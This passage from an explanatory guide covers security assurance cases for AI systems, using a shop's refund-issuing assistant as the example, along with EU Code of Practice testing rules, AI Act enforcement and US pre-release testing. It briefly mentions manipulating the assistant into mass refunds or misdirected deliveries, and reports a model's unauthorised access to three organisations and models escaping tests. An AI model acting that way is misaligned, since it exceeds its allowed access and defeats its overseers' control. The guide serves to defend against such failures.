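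The people who write an assurance case usually want the claim to be true, and a full table can look convincing even if the argument is poor. The shop should therefore ask someone else to try to refute the argument. A good reviewer might notice that the cap applies to each refund, so one successful message could trigger 20 refunds of €50. That attack would cost the shop €1,000 even if all the evidence in the table were accurate. Limiting the total refunded to each customer as well would fix this.

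The voluntary EU *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a similar approach for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, for each model, of why its risks are acceptable. They also agree to list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which are defeaters, though the code does not call them that.

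### How evidence expires

Suppose the shop finishes its case in March, and in April researchers publish a flaw in the inference server's software. The shop has changed nothing, but its penetration test no longer shows that outsiders can't get in, because the testers didn't know about the flaw. After installing the fix, the shop should repeat the parts of the test that involved that server.

In June, the shop installs a new version of the model. The 3,000 attacks tested the old version, so their results no longer count as evidence, but the account check and the secret scan are still valid.

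In September, the assistant gets a tool for changing delivery addresses. A manipulated assistant could now send another customer's sofa to a thief. More tests of the refund service won't address this risk, so the shop needs a new claim.

Attackers can also improve while the system stays the same. AI models beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network in April 2026 and its hardest one by December. A security case written in April that assumed only skilled professionals could carry out such an attack would have had to be revised within a year. To track these changes, the shop can record the date of each piece of evidence, the version tested and the events that would invalidate it.

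Developers who sign the Code agree to update their report if they have good reason to think that something has materially undermined the justification. Samwald and colleagues' examples include further training, new tools, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and new evidence that the original tests were inaccurate. A developer that deliberately changes the model has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For their most capable models, developers also send an update at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away.

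### What independent testers add, and what they need

In an earlier example, one clean test lowered the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 29%. A second clean test with the same detection rate lowers it to about 14% if the two tests miss flaws independently. If the second test misses exactly the same flaws as the first, the probability stays at about 29%.

A second team is most useful when its tools and assumptions differ from the first team's. Outsiders who work from the company's own list of servers and library of attacks may miss whatever the company missed. Outsiders have less reason to hide a flaw that the company's engineers created, but this advantage shrinks if the company can hire a more lenient firm next year.

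Testers need enough access and time. For evaluations of a model's dangers, the Code has developers give testers access, as appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. That version would be valuable to a thief, so the developer also has to secure the testing. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most of these evaluations.

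Testers also need to be free to publish, because a developer with a veto could show buyers only the good results. When outsiders evaluate a model already on the market, the Code lets the developer delay publication by up to 30 business days after learning of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Because prompt injection has no complete fix, a developer could use this exception to justify long delays by arguing that any published attack helps attackers. Testers can often address that concern by publishing the type of weakness and the success rate without the exact text of the attack.

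Fear of a lawsuit can keep testers from reporting what they find. Developers who sign the Code agree not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against the outside evaluators they select. In return, the evaluators must follow the developer's disclosure procedure and must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. The promise doesn't clearly protect a customer who finds a flaw by accident, and it doesn't bind prosecutors or the developer's cloud provider.

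The shop could provide a reporting channel with a single web page that contains a secure contact address, a description of the testing the shop allows, a promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules, and the expected reply time. The shop would also need someone to read the messages.

### Security assurance in the EU Code of Practice

The Code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the EU's AI Board consider it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

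Developers who sign the security commitments first name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Appendix 4.5 then lists seven measures for ensuring that their security meets this goal. Several of the measures depend on "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm the most capable models could cause.

| Measure | Purpose | Qualifiers |
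|---|---|---|
| Independent external security reviews | Check that safeguards work | Applies if internal expertise is inadequate; "regular"; "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
| Red-teaming | Check network and physical access, and find gaps | "Frequent"; "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
| Competitive bug bounties | Have the public test public-facing systems | "As appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
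| Integrity testing of staff | Check the safeguards against insiders | "Periodic" |
| Secure channels for third parties | Make it easier to report flaws | None |
| Intrusion detection tools | Detect suspicious activity | None; covers all networks and devices |
| A security team that handles alerts and breaches | Respond and recover | "Timely and effective" |

The qualifiers leave developers a lot of discretion. The first qualifier is the weakest, because a company without enough security expertise may not realise that it needs an outside review. Developers can also replace any of the seven with an alternative that achieves the same objective, if they justify the choice to the AI Office. None of the seven mentions secret scanning.

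Appendix 3 covers model evaluations, a separate kind of testing that measures what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold up against attacks such as jailbreaking. When a developer hires people to jailbreak its model, that work falls under Appendix 3, and the results don't show whether a thief could copy the weights. A penetration test of the developer's offices and networks, which falls under Appendix 4.5, doesn't show whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

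The two appendices also differ on outside review. Appendix 3 requires a developer to use independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Appendix 4.5 would be stronger if it also required outside review by default.

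These security commitments don't apply to the furniture shop, which doesn't develop advanced models. They also no longer protect its model, since they end once the weights are public. But the shop could use the seven measures as a checklist for its own servers and staff.

### Articles 15 and 55 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems, such as some facial recognition systems, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, they need measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe a penetration test or set a maximum attack success rate.

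Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley reported that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the amendment, late technical standards and other delays made compliance harder than expected. Most systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A support assistant that issues refunds is probably not high-risk.

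Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The Code adds reporting deadlines. For a serious cybersecurity breach, a developer usually has five days after learning that its model was involved.

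*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the security provisions of both articles. One difficulty is that words such as "appropriate" and "adequate" mean little until standards or decisions define them.

Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Office can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It has also opened channels for complaints,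 for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on another developer's model and suspect that developer of breaking the rules.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions under Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarised an October report by Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to the summary, the AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, then questioned OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model's unauthorised access to three organisations.

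Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend when models escape from tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Code also covers the period before release.

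Staffing may limit enforcement as much as the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. With so few people, the office will have to rely heavily on evidence from developers and the testers they choose.

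### Testing before release in the United States

The US has no comparable published set of requirements. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

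In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Government testers may have better access and more expertise than any private firm, and their work may well make models safer. But to cite such a test in an assurance case, a company needs to know which version of the model the testers examined, what attacks they tried and what they found. Without those details, the company can record only that the government had an opportunity to test the model.
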